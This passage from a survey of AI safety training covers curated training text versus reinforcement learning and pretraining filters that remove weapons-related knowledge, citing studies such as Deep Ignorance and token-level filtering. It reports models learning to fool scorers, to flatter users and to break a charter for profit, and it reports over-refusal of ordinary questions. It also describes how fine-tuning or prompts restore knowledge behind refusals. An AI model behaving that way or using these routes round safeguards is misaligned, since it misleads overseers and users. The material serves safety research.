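Training on the documents was also a weak way to teach rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. When the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not trained on the charter documents. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when the team replaced documents that showed those two rules in action with ones that only described them.

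Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In another model, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

### Could chosen text replace reinforcement learning?

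Roger Dearnaley, who has written about this approach for several years, makes the much stronger claim that well-chosen training text could replace reinforcement learning as a way of giving models good values.

Dearnaley argues that reinforcement learning strengthens any trick that fools the scorer, as well as good behaviour, and that a model more capable than its scorer will be good at finding such tricks. Learning to predict text doesn't involve searching for them. If 99% of the AI behaviour in the training text is good, Dearnaley expects the model to behave well about 99% of the time in similar situations. Labels on good and bad behaviour, like those Korbak and colleagues used for toxicity, would let the developer ask for only the good kind. Developers could then give a model good values mostly by choosing data, which they already know how to do.

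Several models could check one another to catch the remaining mistakes. If each of three models is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Critics reply that models trained on the same text tend to make the same mistakes. If all three always fail together, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

The most important objection is that prediction can teach the same unwanted goals. People who choose training examples have the same biases as people who score answers, and may prefer text that flatters them. If an AI agrees with the user in most of the chosen examples, a model may learn to agree even when the user is wrong. The dispatcher experiment, whose main version used no reinforcement learning, shows a related problem. Thousands of correct choices fitted both motives, and a few conflicting ones were enough to change the model's behaviour.

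Another objection is that developers need reinforcement learning to teach models skills. Dearnaley suggests that a model could learn the same skills by predicting examples labelled as good enough. But nobody has such examples for tasks that no one has done, and reinforcement learning can teach procedures that a base model never used. Good values learned from training text would therefore have to survive later training aimed at something else. In OpenAI's experiment, most of the effect did not survive. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

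Dearnaley's argument is still a good reason to teach values through good examples where they exist, since predicting text does not reward a model for finding a scorer's mistakes. But developers have to make sure the rewards they use to teach other skills do not favour behaviour the examples were meant to discourage.

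## Leaving out dangerous technical knowledge

Some accurate, well-written text is dangerous because of what a reader could do with it, such as technical material on biological or chemical weapons. A developer can teach a model to decline questions about such a subject, or try to keep the model from learning it at all. The two approaches may look the same in an ordinary chat, but a model that only declines still has the knowledge, and someone can get past the refusal with a clever prompt or some fine-tuning. The same methods would extract little from a model that never learned the material. This difference matters most for open-weight models, because their developer cannot monitor how people use them or withdraw the copies.

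Filtering could work for dangerous technical knowledge, even though filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising and refusing abuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deep Ignorance* that the earlier results apply to tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, which need no precise knowledge. Technical facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily make up for them.

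### How Deep Ignorance removed a subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on biology research, a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, varying only how they filtered the text.

1. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had labelled as relevant. After a second check, 6,178 terms remained.
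2. Software flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms, which came to 8.4% of the pre-training documents.
3. A small classifier reviewed flagged documents and approved those that looked harmless.

The strong filter skipped the third step and deleted everything flagged. The weak filter did the same in pre-training but used the classifier for the midtraining data. Even with the classifier at both stages, filtering would have added less than 1% to the training compute.

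The team measured knowledge of the removed subject with WMDP-Bio, a four-choice test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version of the test, the model scored each answer separately, so it could not compare them. Guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
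|---|---|---|---|
| Removed subject, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Removed subject, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored close to chance when they could not compare answers. On the multiple-choice version, they beat chance by about half as much as the unfiltered model did, perhaps because general biology knowledge and test-taking tricks still helped. Filtering barely changed general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

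O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subject. For comparison, they did the same to an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Before the fine-tuning, circuit breaking had worked about as well as filtering. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, the research group that led the study, reports that the protected model returned to the unfiltered level after a little of this training. The filtered models were still noticeably below that level after all 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on benign Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores on the removed subject unchanged.

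The team also added false documents about the subject to the midtraining data, expecting them to make the gap last longer, but found no convincing benefit. The false documents often raised test scores, possibly because they taught the model the subject's vocabulary, which would help it guess.

### Anthropic's weapons filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested removing harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. A classifier scored every document for harm, and the team removed those above a cut-off. They trained pairs of models on the same number of examples, one on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text.

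Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing gives 25%, so the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance, which is the 33% reduction that Anthropic reports. Scores on MMLU, chemistry and biology questions, prose and code did not drop significantly. Mathematics results were noisy, and filtering helped at some cut-offs and hurt at others.

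This evidence is encouraging but limited, because even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject. The team also did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

Their comparison of classifiers shows that test scores are a poor substitute for training a model on the text a classifier selects. The best classifier, a large model following written instructions, did very well on synthetic test documents. But when the team used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's accuracy on the dangerous questions instead of lowering it, probably because real web pages differed too much from the synthetic ones.

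### Removing tokens instead of documents

A page about farming may contain two sentences about infectious disease. A document filter must keep or remove the whole page, whereas a token filter can remove just those sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares the two approaches, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject to keep. A small classifier judged each token in context, since "virus" can refer to a disease or to software. In the most effective version, the researchers replaced the flagged tokens with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict.

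Models with 521 million parameters were trained on data filtered at many cut-offs, which removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For any given loss on medical text, token filtering led to a lower loss on biology than document filtering.

Both methods became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less compute than a document-filtered model to reach the same loss on medical text, and more than 7,000 times less than a token-filtered model. The methods differed much less on two medical exams, because both brought scores close to chance. Token filtering also slightly lowered biology scores, but not scores on more distant subjects.

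The researchers then fine-tuned the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, the token-filtered model refused twice as often as the unfiltered one, and its refusal rate on ordinary requests was not noticeably higher. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

A model can learn this kind of refusal just by detecting that a subject is unfamiliar, but the filtered models were poor at telling apart subjects within medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease. A developer who removes a whole field therefore can't expect the model to refuse questions about one part of it and respond sensibly to questions about another.

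### How much retraining it takes to fill the gap

Later studies have consistently found that filtering makes a subject harder to restore, but their estimates of the effect vary widely. Many compare filtering with RMU, a post-training method that steers a model's internal representation of a subject toward random values. In the token-filtering study, the largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as an RMU model to match the unfiltered model's loss, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the unfiltered model's loss took 85 million tokens after filtering and 13 million after RMU.

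In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pre-training data and also trained the model to be worse at predicting some of them. After every 50 ordinary pre-training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on those documents. The table shows how much fine-tuning models with about 1 billion parameters needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

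| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the required fine-tuning by 20 at this size and by 3 in a model with 113 million parameters. It hardly changed the loss on general text, although the model did somewhat worse on biology questions than with filtering alone. The advantage shrank with longer fine-tuning, and by the end of the longest runs, the suppressed models did no better than token-filtered ones at withholding answers to medical questions.

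O'Brien and colleagues measured recovery by counting correct answers, while Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on research papers. The figure of 0.10 million tokens is therefore not directly comparable with the 305 million that failed to close the gap in *Deep Ignorance*. A model trained on educational web pages can probably lower its loss on research papers quickly by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning many of the facts.

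Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that even the longer attack costs only about $50 in computing per run. They found that specialised biology models also regained what filtering had removed, at a similarly low cost, once the missing data was available. Good data may be a larger obstacle than computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP tests and their datasets cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore offers the most protection against people who lack the data or expertise to retrain a model.

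### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of research papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored near chance, but with the relevant abstract in the prompt they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. A search tool could supply the same information, though a person could also use a search engine to find it without the model. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

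Removing facts may also leave skills in place. A model may be able to work out something that no document in its training text states, as models did in the Tsinghua team's invented world of drugs by working backwards from side effects. Filters remove text about a subject, but some of the text that builds a related ability may not mention that subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Cybersecurity skills are likely to be hard to filter out, because finding flaws in software uses the same skills as writing it.

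The experiments provide little evidence about how far reasoning can fill such gaps, because even the largest language models tested had only about 7 billion parameters and limited abilities. The token-filtering researchers suggest that filtering may become more effective as models grow, then less effective as very capable models learn from the few examples that a filter misses. They expect it to remain useful even then. A model that has to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject gives monitoring software more text in which to detect the problem.

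Missed examples already matter in small models. When the same researchers deliberately added errors to their classifier's labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this also removes more harmless material. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents in one test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Shilov and colleagues propose a method that depends less on perfect labels. They confine what the model learns from labelled dangerous text to a small group of parameters and delete that group after training. Much of what the model learns from unlabelled dangerous text ends up in the same group. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% slower.

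Another problem is that dangerous knowledge often has good uses. Vaccine research, for example, overlaps with weapons research. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could offer a filtered model to the public and a fuller one to trusted users. Training a separate model for every group would be expensive, so Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained a single model with a removable module for each sensitive subject (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). With a module switched off, the model behaved much like one trained on filtered text, and it resisted retraining better than a model treated with RMU or similar methods. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the effect on removed subjects grew with size, while performance on other subjects fell little.

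There is also an argument for keeping the knowledge in private models. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) put a special token in front of dangerous sentences and later taught the model to answer dangerous questions only after that token and refuse them otherwise. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the average on three groups of MMLU subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy to 1.9%, but it also reduced the MMLU average to 47.9% because the model refused many harmless questions.

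Lee and colleagues found that models refused more selectively when they knew more of the dangerous material. This is consistent with the token-filtering result, which concerned refusing questions about a whole field. To refuse only the dangerous questions within a field, a model needs to know both the dangerous and the harmless material. But Lee and colleagues' method depends on the company controlling the software around the model, so it offers no protection once the parameters are public.

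### A narrow gap in a broad corpus

None of the successful filters produced anything like a small curated corpus. *Deep Ignorance* kept more than 90% of its documents, and its models' scores on most general tests stayed about the same. Models trained only on synthetic text lost far more general knowledge, including harmless facts.

Training only on curated data doesn't guarantee that a model will know nothing about a dangerous subject either. SYNTH's source articles include specialised ones on medicine and chemistry, chosen because they are useful. A broadly trained teacher model could also add facts that the developer left out of the sources. With either approach, a developer who wants to reliably exclude a subject therefore has to search the training data for it and test the model afterwards.

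It is hard to tell how widely companies do this. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI reported filtering hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pre-training text of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies have the resources for such work but reveal very little about their pre-training. Beam's developers have deferred filtering for specific dangers to future training data. This is risky for an open-weight model because later filtering cannot remove knowledge from copies people have already downloaded.
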